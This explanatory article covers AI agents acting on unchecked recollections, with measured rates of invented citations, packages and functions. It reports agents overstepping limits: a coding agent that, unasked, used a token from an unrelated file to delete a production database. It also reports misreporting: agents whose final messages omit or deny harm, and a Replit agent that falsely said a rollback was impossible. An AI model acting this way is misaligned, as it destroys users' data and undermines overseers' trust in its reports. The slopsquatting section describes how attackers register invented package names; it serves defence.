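# When AI agents should check what they remember before acting on it

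## What does it mean for an AI agent to act on a recollection?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, carries out tasks by running commands, editing files and calling online services. Many of these actions depend on recollections, which are claims the agent takes from its training or saved notes rather than from something it has just read. For example, it may recall the name of a software package or the effect of a command. Some recollections are correct and others are invented, but they look alike. An agent can often test a recollection before acting on it, though this takes time and money. Researchers have begun to measure how often agents need to run such tests and how often they do.

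### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. According to the founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system where developers test changes, when it ran into a credential mismatch. Nobody had asked it to delete anything. It searched for an access token, found one in a file unrelated to the task, and sent a single request to Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's data, to delete a storage volume. That volume held the live database, which was deleted in nine seconds.

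Reports differ by a day on when the deletion happened. Farrant (2026), in *An AI agent deleted a company’s entire database in 9 seconds*, says Crane confirmed the recovery on a Monday, "two days after the incident", which implies Saturday 25 April. Crane's own post shows that the deletion happened on Friday 24 April. In it, he places the deletion "yesterday afternoon" and calls 23 April the day before it, and Jacobs, in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, shows the post with the date 25 April.

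Railway kept a volume's backups on the volume itself, so they disappeared with it, and the newest copy that Crane could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, rental firms had no record of the customers who came to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Railway later recovered the data, according to a message from Crane on 27 April reproduced in Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*. Railway used its own backups, which *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) describes as a layer that the agent could not reach.

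Railway's design did much to turn one bad request into a loss. Customers had 48 hours to undo a deletion made through the company's website, but the same deletion made through the API, the interface that programs use, took effect at once. Railway has since given API deletions the same 48 hours. The token was also far too powerful. Crane had created it to manage web domains, but it could delete any volume in the account. Crane wrote that Railway offered nothing narrower. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed but concedes that the process for creating one did not make the choice obvious. Reading the API documentation would have revealed at least part of the danger. A Railway employee quotes it in *Postgress volume lost*, a support thread about a volume that another customer lost on 13 April: "This will permanently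 delete the volume and all its data."

### What the confession is worth

Crane then asked the agent why it had deleted the volume. The agent listed the rules it had broken and wrote, "I guessed instead of verifying". By this account, it had assumed that deleting a staging volume would affect only staging. Crane presents the reply as the agent "on the record", and most of the press coverage did the same. But the reply is weak evidence of what happened inside the model, because the agent generated it afterward, in answer to a question that presupposed a fault, and anyone who had the command and the rules could have written something similar. A session log could confirm that the agent looked nothing up before the deletion, but not that it guessed. The distinction matters because a guess implies some doubt at the time. If there was no sign of doubt in the model, an instruction to check whenever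 unsure would not have prevented the deletion.

Other evidence also suggests that agents' accounts of themselves are unreliable. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt 96 reported agent incidents offline and ran current models through them. It set aside the agents' own accounts, and the final message omitted or denied the harm in 77 of 136 harmful sessions with Gemini 3.5 Flash and in 18 of 49 with GPT-5.6-luna. The PocketOS agent, if it erred at all, blamed itself too much, but fluent self-blame is no more reliable than denial. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six frontier models on judging authors' ages, and the model that most readily named its own stereotyping afterwards was also the one most governed by it. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) found that models' reports about their own state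 follow cues in the surrounding text. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), what other models said about themselves predicted a model's behaviour better than its own statements did.

Self-report can in principle be informative. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) reports that after a model was trained on a fixed set of self-explanations, its explanations tracked later changes in its behaviour. But a single confession is weak evidence when there is nothing to compare it against.

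### How a model writes, and what an agent adds

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given all the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The program picks one, usually a likely one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are billions of numbers set by training on a very large body of text. What a model can state from its weights alone is its parametric memory. No step in generating a sentence compares it with the world. Still, predicting text well might require some internal signal of whether a fact is familiar, and experimenters can look for one. The procedure alone therefore doesn't justify the conclusion of David Gerard, a critic quoted in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (Chandler, 2026), that a chatbot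 could never tell true from false.

On the page, at any rate, there is no such signal. Compare two commands:

`npx jscodeshift`

`npx react-codeshift`

The program npx downloads a package from npm, the public registry of JavaScript code, and runs it. Until January 2026, the package react-codeshift did not exist. According to the security company Aikido, a language model had combined the names of two real packages, jscodeshift and react-codemod. Both jscodeshift and react-codeshift follow the field's naming conventions, and a model generates both names by the same procedure, so a reader who doesn't already know which one is real can't tell from the names.

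An agent runs this text generator in a loop. The surrounding program gives the model its standing instructions, the user's task and a list of tools. The model writes a tool call, which is a request to run outside software such as a search engine, a package registry or a shell. The program runs it and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. Even a very small loop can give a false sentence lasting effects, and the agent's later steps then build on them. The agent that Kaya and colleagues built for their experiment, for example, stops after 15 turns and has only three tools, which run a database statement, list what the database contains and file a report.

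### Where an agent's beliefs come from

Here, a belief is any claim that an agent's next action depends on. This definition doesn't depend on whether the agent has inner experience. An agent's beliefs come from its weights, the text currently in its context, its stored memory, and its record of what it has done.

The weights supply general knowledge, such as what a command does or how hosting companies usually separate staging from production. This knowledge stops at the date of training. If the PocketOS confession is accurate, the agent had not read Railway's documentation, so its belief that the deletion would stay within staging came from the weights.

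The text in view includes the user's request, open files and the results of tool calls. It is usually the best evidence an agent has, though it can be out of date. Kaya and colleagues describe a case from February 2026 in which an agent working for the course platform DataTalks.Club relied on an outdated file describing the company's servers and ran a teardown command that deleted the production database. An agent can also fail to use what it has read. Wang and colleagues had a separate model read 164 harmful sessions. In 64 of them a tool output had already shown the hazard, and in none did the agent name the hazard before acting.

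Stored memory consists of notes that an agent saved in earlier sessions and reads back later. These notes can preserve invented information, as can skills, the instruction files that developers share for coding agents to read. *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands* traces the invented package name react-codeshift to a batch of 47 machine-written skills. By the time Charlie Eriksen registered the name with an empty package on 14 January 2026, 237 code repositories mentioned it and some agents were trying to install it. Deleting a note does not always remove it permanently. In an experiment described in *Safe Personal RSI* (2026), researchers deleted an itinerary entry from an agent's memory, confirmed that it was gone, left the agent idle for 11 minutes and found an entry there again. The original conversation was still available, so the memory system could extract the fact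 again.

Finally, an agent relies on its own record of the session, including which steps it has taken and what the user has ruled out. When a session grows longer than the text a model can take in, the software compacts the record into a summary. Wang and colleagues cite an assistant that lost its user's instruction to suggest deletions rather than make them when its record was compacted, and then deleted more than 200 emails. The record can also be false from the start. In the experiment by Kaya and colleagues, at least 4% of the reports that agents wrote after causing damage missed or denied the change, and any agent that reads such a report in a later session inherits the error.

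### Why acting differs from answering

A person who gets a false answer may know better or ask for a source, but a tool call based on a false belief goes to a machine. Abdelwahab explains that Railway's API carried out the agent's request just as it would have carried out one from an automated deployment script. The token was valid and the command well formed, so the deletion ran before anyone read about it.

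How much this matters depends on whether someone can undo the effect. Kaya and colleagues gave small open-weight models routine jobs on nine database systems, in 9,468 trials. They found that the systems differed more in what they let an operator undo than in what a mistake destroys. With default settings, permanent loss of protected data ranged from none in 432 trials on Apache Cassandra, which takes a snapshot before it drops or empties a table, to 15% of trials on MySQL and SQLite. The MySQL figure is partly due to the experiment's setup, which cleared a log that might have allowed recovery. Across all systems, more than half of the trials with losses lost only a backup copy.

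One result from the same experiment closely resembles the PocketOS case. On the database system Valkey, 23 of the 57 trials with losses came from a command that the agent meant for staging but that emptied production, because every new connection opens in the database that happened to hold the production data. The command itself contains no error, but the agent had a false belief about which database it would run on, and nobody could see that belief by reading the command.

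Agents can also be wrong about whether an action can be undone. In July 2025, an agent from the software company Replit deleted a customer's production database and then told the customer that a rollback was impossible, but the platform's rollback restored the data.

Many reported accidents involve an agent acting on the wrong target. Of the 72 incidents with real-world harm that Wang and colleagues catalogued from January 2025 to October 2026, 62 involved no attacker. The most frequent cause, with 23 incidents, was acting on the wrong environment, path, recipient or amount. The catalogue covers only public reports, and its labels do not separate a false recollection from a misread file, so it does not show how many of these accidents a lookup would have prevented. Newer models still have such accidents. In July 2026, Antipov reported in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил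 о своей ошибке* that Claude Opus 5 had mistaken a production environment for a test one, and that backups saved only part of the data.

### Basic terms

Confabulation is a false recollection, such as the name react-codeshift, that a model produces as fluently as a true one and with no intent to deceive. The word comes from the study of human memory, where it describes patients who sincerely fill gaps in their memory with inventions. Healthy people do something similar in experiments on choice blindness, where researchers secretly swap the option a participant picked and many participants then justify a choice they never made. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) notes that people can be highly confident in such mistaken reports. Hallucination is a more common and looser word for invented output. A hallucination rate is the share of outputs that are invented,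 and it is hard to interpret without knowing whether the outputs counted are package names, citations or whole answers.

A check is any step that tests a recollection before the action that depends on it. Examples include looking up a package name in the npm registry and asking a hosting company which environments use a volume. Whether a check is worth making depends on how much effort it takes and whether the result could change what the agent does. Abstention means declining to answer or act because the agent does not know the needed fact well enough. For example, an agent that cannot find out what a volume is for can stop and ask the user. A model's knowledge boundary is the line between the questions it reliably answers from its weights and those it does not.

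Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. A model that names 100 packages, with 80% confidence in each, is well calibrated if about 80 of them exist and overconfident if only 50 do. Good calibration alone is not enough for an agent to decide what to look up. If 80 of the packages exist, the confidence figures are accurate, but they are the same for every name, so the agent can't use them to identify the 20 false ones.

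For that, the scores have to separate true items from false ones, which is usually measured by the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen true item scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, with a tie counting as half. Suppose two real packages score 0.9 and 0.6, and two invented ones score 0.7 and 0.2. The real package scores higher in three of the four possible real-invented pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Perfect separation gives 1.0 and chance gives 0.5. The model that attached 80% to everything also gets 0.5, however well calibrated it is, because every pair is a tie.

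The score can instead come from the model's activations, the numbers that the network computes as it processes text. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a piece of information from these activations. To build one for package names, they could have a model produce 1,000 names, record the activations behind each, look up every name in the registry, and train the classifier on 800 of them to predict which packages exist. Its AUROC on the other 200 shows how well the activations separate real names from invented ones. A high AUROC would mean that the information is present in the network, but the model might still not use it when it writes the next command.

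## How often do language models invent citations?

Most false statements by language models are hard to count, because someone has to pick each claim out of the text, find evidence about it and decide whether the two agree. Invented citations are easier to count, because a cited work either exists or doesn't, and large public indexes list most of the scholarly works that do. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied citations for this reason in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*.

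Researchers have measured how often models invent references when asked for them and how often invented references appear in published work. In a biomedical test without web search, models released in 2026 invented a reference in about a third of their responses. In three of the four archives that Zhao and colleagues examined, invented references make up less than half a percent of all references. The gap between these figures doesn't measure how well people check references, because many references in published papers never came from a model.

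### When someone asks a model for a reference

*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) describes an early count from 2023, in which Walters and Wilder had two OpenAI models write short literature reviews on 42 topics and then checked all 636 references by hand. GPT-3.5 had invented 55% of its references and GPT-4 18%.

The best current figure comes from Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*. They took 69 passages from published biomedical papers, removed one reference from each, and asked 26 models to supply its title, authors, journal, year and a database identifier. The newest model dates from May 2026, and none could search the web. The researchers looked for every title in four bibliographic indexes and counted a reference as fabricated if no indexed paper matched it. By this standard, 55.4% of the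 24,518 responses contained a fabricated reference. For the five models from 2026, the figure was 35.3%.

The share of requests that drew an invented reference ranged from 10.2% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 98.4% for the very small Ministral 3B. Opus 4.8's rate is low partly because it declined 52.1% of the requests, replying that it could not supply reliable details. When it did answer, it invented the reference 21.3% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never declined and invented the reference 13.0% of the time. Opus 4.8 therefore gave fewer false references per request, but a reference it supplied was less likely to be real than one from Sonnet 4.5.

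Many of the references to real papers were also partly wrong. In 7,581 responses, the title and identifier matched the same real paper, but only about half of these responses listed the authors correctly. In the others, the model typically named the right first author and invented the rest. No model got every field right in more than 54.6% of its responses.

This test may be harder than ordinary use. In 50 of the 69 passages, the reference that the researchers removed was itself a published invention, so the model had no original to recall, and perhaps no real paper fitted the passage. The prompt also demanded complete details, which a user might not do. But other tests have found a similar spread. In *GhostCite* (2026), 13 models invented between 14.23% and 94.93% of their citations. The rate rose with the date that the model gave for the cited work, from 27.61% for 2000 to 98.75% for 2025.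 A model has seen little or nothing about papers that appeared close to the end of its training.

Newer models do not always invent fewer citations. *ResearchMath-14K* (2026), a project on research-level mathematics, compared older and newer versions of open models without internet access. The share of references that were invented rose from 10.2% to 20.1% for DeepSeek and from 5.3% to 13.8% for Kimi. For Qwen, it stayed level in one pair of models and fell from 22.2% to 14.7% in another. However, the newer model in every pair cited much more, so a reader would see more invented references per response even where the share had fallen. The paper conjectures that training with search tools makes citing a habit that continues when the tools are missing, but it did not test this.

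Web search makes invented citations less common but does not eliminate them. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested the web addresses that ten search-equipped systems gave as sources. They counted an address as invented if it did not load and the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages, had no copy of it. The rate ranged from 3.0% to 13.3%. This method would also count a real address that stopped working before the archive saved it, so the figures could be too high, although Rao and colleagues consider them a lower bound.

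They also found that deep research agents, which search in many steps and write long reports, invented 10.7% of their addresses, compared with 4.8% for systems that search once. But they tested only two such agents, and Google's supplied most of the addresses. Google's agent invented 13.3% and OpenAI's 3.5%, so the combined rate reflects Google's product more than agents in general. All ten systems used models from 2025 or earlier, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1.

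### What reaches published papers

Zhao and colleagues extracted 111 million references from 2.5 million papers in four archives, dated from 2020 to August 2025. Researchers post papers before peer review on arXiv, mainly in physics, mathematics and computing, and on bioRxiv, in biology. SSRN holds working papers in social science, law and the humanities. PubMed Central holds peer-reviewed journal articles, and the team took a 10% sample of its recent papers.

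A program first extracted the title from each reference and searched for it in an index built from two large catalogues, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. This matched 95.1% of the references. Many of the others cited non-academic sources or had titles that the program had extracted badly. The team used a small language model, GPT-4o-mini, to discard references that were probably not academic, which reduced the unmatched share to 2.33%. Extracting the remaining titles again and repeating the search reduced it to 1.54%. Finally, the team looked up these references in Google Scholar and accepted a reference if there was a matching record or if several papers had cited a work with the same title.

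A reference that fails all these steps may still point to a real work if the indexes lack it or the reference garbles its title. Such cases existed before chatbots, and their share stayed fairly stable until late 2022. Zhao and colleagues used that level as a baseline and interpreted any excess as invention. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 references had no match in 2021 and 14 had none in 2025. The method would count 4 of the 14 as invented but could not identify which 4.

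The estimates for August 2025 were as follows:

| Archive | Invented share of references | Invented references that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |

If the trend continued to the end of the year, the four archives received 146,932 invented references in 2025. The steepest growth began in mid-2024, about 18 months after ChatGPT's release. Zhao and colleagues suggest the delay may reflect the later arrival of AI search and of research assistants that produce citations automatically.

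The design cannot identify any single invention, nor can it prove that language models caused the excess, since anything else that made references harder to match after 2022 would have the same effect. Supporting evidence comes from fields of arXiv with more signs of AI-assisted writing, which had higher rates of invention, with a moderate correlation of 0.44. The same pattern held for individual papers. The method also misses some inventions. A false title passes once several papers have cited it, and a real work passes even if it doesn't support the claim it is cited for.

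Invented references are spread thinly across papers. On arXiv, the share of papers in which up to a tenth of the references had no match grew by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half had no match grew by only 0.1. This fits authors accepting a few of a model's suggestions without looking them up better than it fits a small group producing wholly fake papers. Invented references also tend to credit well-known people. When the named authors were real researchers, they had published 68.8% more than those named in comparable real citations, so a familiar name is poor evidence that a reference is real.

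### How many inventions get past reviewers

Moderators at arXiv screen papers before they appear. Zhao and colleagues obtained 30,981 manuscripts that the moderators had rejected. In August 2025, the rate of invented references in such manuscripts was 2.2%, 4.5 times the rate in accepted ones. The researchers estimate that 78.8% of invented references still pass moderation, which is not surprising, since arXiv does not ask moderators to audit reference lists. The moderators probably reject these papers for other faults that tend to accompany invented references.

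Peer review also catches few invented references. Zhao and colleagues took 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references, checked their published versions in PubMed Central, and estimate that 85.3% of the invented references were still there. This figure is too high if some of those references are real works missing from the indexes, because an editor would have no reason to remove them. But it is consistent with a survey for *GhostCite*, in which 76.7% of reviewers said they did not check references thoroughly.

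### Audits that confirm each case

Other researchers have looked for individual invented citations, usually by having software flag suspicious references and then searching for each one by hand. These audits give lower counts, but they can identify which references are false.

In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) examined all 17,842 papers from three leading conferences on language processing, ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, in 2024 and 2025. Their software flagged 2,950 papers, but a manual search confirmed an invented reference in only 295, so a venue that relied on the software alone would have been wrong about nine in ten of the flagged papers. The number of affected papers rose from 20 in 2024 (0.28% of that year's papers) to 275 in 2025 (2.59%). At EMNLP 2025, the latest of the conferences, the share was 3.7%.

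The numbers are smaller in computing education. For *Testing Our Foundations*, a paper for a February 2027 conference, Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2027) screened 113,588 references in papers published since 2021. They confirmed 30 invented references in 14 papers, all from 2025 and 2026. At the field's main conference, the SIGCSE Technical Symposium, the number of invented references rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026, when 2.3% of papers contained at least one. Only 13 of the 30 were invented outright. The other 17 combined a real paper's title with false details, always including at least some false authors, so a check that searches only for the title would accept them. Topaz and colleagues found similar errors when they asked models directly.

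Bienz, Pearson and Garcia de Gonzalo (2026), in *The Case of the Mysterious Citations*, compared the 2021 and 2025 proceedings of four high-performance computing conferences, from before and after the spread of chatbots. They found no untraceable citations in 2021 and 38 in 2025, in 13 of 353 papers. All four conferences required authors to disclose AI use, but none of the papers acknowledged using it for citations. The researchers also tried to make ChatGPT 5 invent a citation outright and could not, although it regularly gave wrong authors and invalid identifiers. They expect wholly invented citations to disappear as models improve.

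Published papers did not yet show such a decline in early 2026. Topaz's group had earlier audited PubMed Central for a letter in *The Lancet*, and found that the share of papers with an invented reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026). In the first seven weeks of 2026, it reached one in 277. Authors may have used older models for these papers, though, because a paper can take many months to appear.

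The *Lancet* audit also found growth, but at a much lower level than Zhao and colleagues did. It flagged 4,046 of 97.1 million references, or about 0.004%, according to The Decoder. The estimate by Zhao and colleagues for the same archive is more than sixty times higher. This is partly because the audit's total includes 2023, when invented references were rarer. The audit also left out references without a PubMed identifier and did not estimate how many inventions it had missed, as Practical Neurology notes, so its figure is best read as a minimum. The estimate by Zhao and colleagues could be too high if ordinary matching errors have increased since 2022.

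None of these audits can prove where a false reference came from. Sakai and colleagues warn against treating every case as AI output, because authors may copy a false entry from Google Scholar or a reference manager. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of Google Scholar entries that match no real publication and exist only because other papers cite them. An author, or an agent writing a bibliography, could look up an invented work there and find an entry for it.

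### Invented cases in court

Lawyers have also filed briefs that cite invented judgments. In court, the opposing side has a reason to look up every case, and judges can punish the lawyer who signed the brief. In autumn 2026, a federal judge in New York ordered a lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had discovered false AI-generated citations in his filings, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. The judge had already ended the case as a sanction. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a federal magistrate judge in Delaware found that three lawyers had broken professional rules with a brief that cited invented authorities. The judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on two and spared the third, who had received the brief at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors.

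Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, maintains a database of such cases from around the world. It had reached 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). A separate British list by the barrister Matthew Lee reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

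In February 2026, the Fifth Circuit (2026), a US federal appeals court, cited Charlotin's database and wrote that the problem "shows no sign of abating". The counts have since fallen. Robert gives 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 so far for the fourth, which would end with about 200 at that pace. Charlotin attributes most of the decline to better models and tools, and he doesn't consider the total large.

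The decline may be real, but the database is a poor way to measure it. Charlotin explains in *AI Hallucination Cases* that it covers court decisions about hallucinated material, not all false citations in filings. A decision can come long after the filing, so the counts for 2026 partly reflect older models. In the Delaware case, for example, the brief dated from the previous year. Courts may also have stopped writing about minor cases. Nobody knows how many filings lawyers now draft with AI, so we cannot calculate a rate per filing from the counts.

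## How often do coding models invent packages and functions?

Invented package names are about as easy to count as invented citations, because a public index shows whether each one exists. They can do more immediate harm, since a coding agent may install a package seconds after naming it. In the best recent test, about 4% to 5% of the packages models named did not exist. Models also invent functions inside real packages, and they recall functions and parameters from a different version of the package. Version errors are harder to notice because the code often still runs.

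### From a name to a running program

Developers download code by name from public package registries. The JavaScript registry, npm, holds about 4.2 million package names, and the Python registry, PyPI, holds about 857,000. Churilov (2026) notes in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* that anyone with an email address can publish on either one, and that neither reviews a first upload.

Running `pip install` with a package name fetches whatever PyPI holds under that exact name, and the installation can run code that the publisher wrote. If a model recalls a name that nobody has registered, the command fails, and an agent can read the error and try something else. But unlike an invented court case, an invented package can become real, because anyone can register the name and choose what the package does. If someone has, the command succeeds, the publisher's code runs with whatever access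 the agent has, and the agent sees no sign of a mistake.

Attackers can exploit this by registering malware under names that models tend to invent, a practice called slopsquatting. Seth Larson suggested the word in April 2025, according to *slopsquatting meets dependency confusion* (2025). To find these names, an attacker asks models ordinary programming questions and checks which packages in the answers are missing from the registry. The attacker then publishes malware under some of those names and waits for a model to suggest one to somebody else. An attacker could imitate Churilov's survey of five models, which cost about $1,160 in model fees. A registry's logs would be an even better guide, because their records of failed requests show which missing packages people try to install.

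The attack depends on models repeating the package names they invent, and they often do. Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, took 500 prompts that had produced an invented package and ran each one ten more times. The same invented name came back all ten times for 43% of the prompts and never for 39%. An attacker can therefore find the names that recur by asking the same question several times.

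### Invented package names

The usual baseline also comes from Spracklen and colleagues. They had 16 models write 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code in response to questions from the programming forum Stack Overflow and tasks another model had written from package descriptions. The commercial models, all from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 series, invented 5.2% of the packages they named, while the open models invented 21.7%.

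In April 2026, Churilov ran the same prompts on five newer models and collected 199,840 answers. The paper's fourth version, from November 2026, replaces the earlier results, which relied on old package lists and counted some correct code as wrong. A Python import statement names a module, whose name can differ from the package's. For example, `import yaml` loads a package that PyPI lists as PyYAML. For the new version, Churilov removed the identified cases of this kind, then looked up each remaining name in the live registries by two methods, in two rounds at least 12 hours apart. A name still counts as invented if somebody registered it after the model produced it. These changes lowered every model's rate by about a fifth.

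| Model | Invented share of package mentions | Share of answers with an invented package |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% |

GPT-5.4-mini has the highest rate of invented packages per mention and the lowest per answer. The two rankings differ mainly because it declined or returned no usable code for 31.51% of the prompts, and an answer without code cannot contain an invented package.

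The best of the five models is about level with the best model of 2024, GPT-4 Turbo, which invented 3.59% of the packages it named. Open models have improved more, and DeepSeek V3.2 now falls within the commercial range. Small open models still do much worse. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested eight models, which together invented 24.7% of the Python packages they named. A Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters invented 47.9% of the packages it named across the whole test (48,330 of 100,896). The Python rate for all eight models would have been 32.3% if the test had counted modules from Python's standard library as missing packages, because those modules come with the language and the registry does not list them.

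The comparison with 2024 is approximate. Spracklen and colleagues got most of their package names by asking each model which packages the code or the task required, whereas Churilov took them from install commands and import statements. The prompts have also been public since January 2025, so the newer models may have seen them in training, which would lower their rates of invented packages.

The figures also don't directly measure how often today's agents install the wrong package. All four companies have since released newer models, and Churilov ran the five without tools, so the rates measure only what those models recalled. An agent that can search a registry might discover that a package is missing before it writes the install command.

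### Where the names come from

Most invented package names are not misspellings of real names or the names of deleted packages. Of the 76,489 invented Python names that Spracklen and colleagues examined, only 13.4% were within two characters of a real package's name. Another 8.7% were real JavaScript packages that a model had suggested for Python code. Only 133 names, or 0.17%, had belonged to packages since removed from PyPI.

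In that study, 81% of the invented names each came from only one model. But Churilov found 104 names that all five of the newer models invented, 88 for PyPI and 16 for npm. Just over half of them differ by one character from a registered package. Four come from Ember, a JavaScript framework whose modules have names such as `@ember/service`. Developers import the modules by these names, but Ember ships them inside its main package, so there is no separate package to install. A model can recall a real module name from Ember code and mistakenly use it as a package name.

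Outsiders cannot register the Ember names, because Ember's organisation owns the prefix. But if anyone can register a shared name, one malicious package could reach users of models from four companies.

### What became of the invented names

By November 2026, somebody had registered 25 of the 2,282 names the models had invented in April, or about 1%. One package contained malware, which npm removed, and two were empty. Churilov did not inspect the other 22, and some may be ordinary packages or names that researchers registered so that attackers couldn't.

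These figures allow a rough estimate of the risk. If agents name 10,000 packages and invent 4.5% of them, about 450 of the names would be false, and somebody would register about five of those within six months, perhaps most of them harmlessly. This estimate assumes that people are no more likely to register common invented names than rare ones. It could be too low, because a competent attacker would choose the common ones.

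An earlier, longer version of the list of names that all five models invented was accidentally public from 30 April to 7 November, which provides some evidence about whether publishing such names encourages attackers. Somebody registered one of the 104 names still on the list (1.0%), compared with 24 of the 2,178 names not on it (1.1%). The main statistical test also found no effect, but it could have detected only a large one, such as a rise from 1% to about 10%.

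At least 23 of the names that the models suggested had already hosted malware, which the registries later removed. The attackers may not have found these names by asking a model, since registering near-misspellings of popular packages is a much older trick. But the models kept suggesting the names after the malware was gone. Placeholders now occupy the 13 names that were on npm.

### When somebody else supplies the false name

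In Churilov's test, the model chose every package itself. An agent can also receive a false name from a user or a file. The name react-codeshift, for example, spread through instruction files for coding agents. Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) tested how models respond in such cases in *Refusing the Impossible*, giving 17 open-weight models 270 requests that no program could satisfy. Some required a package, compiler option or library feature that did not exist, and others were mathematically impossible.

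One request was for help with dotenv-vault-lite, a nonexistent npm package that would supposedly load settings from a file. Of the 17 models, 16 wrote as if it existed. DeepSeek-V3.2 supplied an install command, an example, a set of options, a TypeScript version and a security tip. MiniMax-M3 attributed another nonexistent package, for cleaning web input, to Microsoft. A reader who believed that would have less reason to look the package up.

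Across all 270 requests, the models wrote code with no basis in any real library or method 54% of the time and refused 31% of the time. Most of the remaining answers avoided the problem sensibly, for example by correcting a misspelled name. The rate of baseless answers ranged from 23% for MiniMax-M3 to 90% for CodeLlama 7B. Two thirds of the baseless answers contained no warning, and in another 19% the model said something might be wrong but wrote the code anyway. The models refused only one of 1,547 matched requests that they could have satisfied.

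Larger models were much better at recognising mathematical impossibility. They improved less on things that merely happened not to exist:

| Model size | Baseless answers, impossible in theory | Baseless answers, plausible but nonexistent | Baseless answers, npm and Rust packages only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 7 billion parameters | 84% | 88% | 100% |
| 14 to 32 billion | 49% | 71% | 90% |
| 80 billion and above | 32% | 61% | 85% |

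A plausible explanation is that an impossibility theorem appears in many textbooks, but no text records that a particular package was never published. The wording of the request also seemed to matter. Models gave baseless answers to 64% of requests for internal documentation and 43% of requests from someone who claimed to be learning the language. Each task appeared in only one wording, so differences between the tasks may explain part of this gap.

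DeepSeek V3.2 appears in both studies. It invented 4.80% of the packages it chose for itself, but went along with all 22 requests that named a nonexistent JavaScript or Rust package. The two figures measure different things, and the second comes from prompts that Dasu and colleagues designed to mislead. Even so, the fact that a model rarely invents packages on its own is not evidence that it will notice a false name in its notes. The benchmark did not include any closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

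### Invented functions and parameters

A model can recall functions or parameters that a real package doesn't have. Calling an invented function usually causes an error when the program reaches that line. Attackers can't register the missing function as they could a missing package, because the package's maintainers control its contents.

Estimates of how often coding models invent packages and functions vary widely. *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation* (Miranda-Pena, Reeson and colleagues, 2026) found nonexistent library features in 8.1% to 40% of responses. But it tested mostly old or small models, such as GPT-4 and Gemma 2 2B, and counted every type error, some of which may be ordinary bugs.

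*LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov and colleagues, 2026) gives more precise results for newer models. It records which functions and parameters existed in 29 versions of three Python libraries, PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy, so that a program can classify each answer by looking it up. The 13 models had no tools and, in the main test, were not allowed to reason before answering.

In one task, models filled in a missing function call in real code, given a description of the function and the library version. For PyTorch functions that had changed between versions, GPT-5.5 named the right function in 90.4% of cases, a real but wrong one in 5.1%, and one that had never existed in 3.7%. The figures for Claude Sonnet 4.6 were 77.1%, 7.9% and 11.8%.

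In another task, the models had to list every parameter of a named function from memory. These are the results for functions whose parameters had changed:

| Model and library | Correct | From another version | Never recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, PyTorch | 87.1% | 6.3% | 6.5% |
| GPT-5.5, SciPy | 79.3% | 4.5% | 16.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, PyTorch | 85.3% | 6.8% | 7.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, SciPy | 78.3% | 5.6% | 16.0% |
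| Gemini 3 Flash, PyTorch | 76.3% | 9.5% | 14.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, SciPy | 72.9% | 6.4% | 20.7% |

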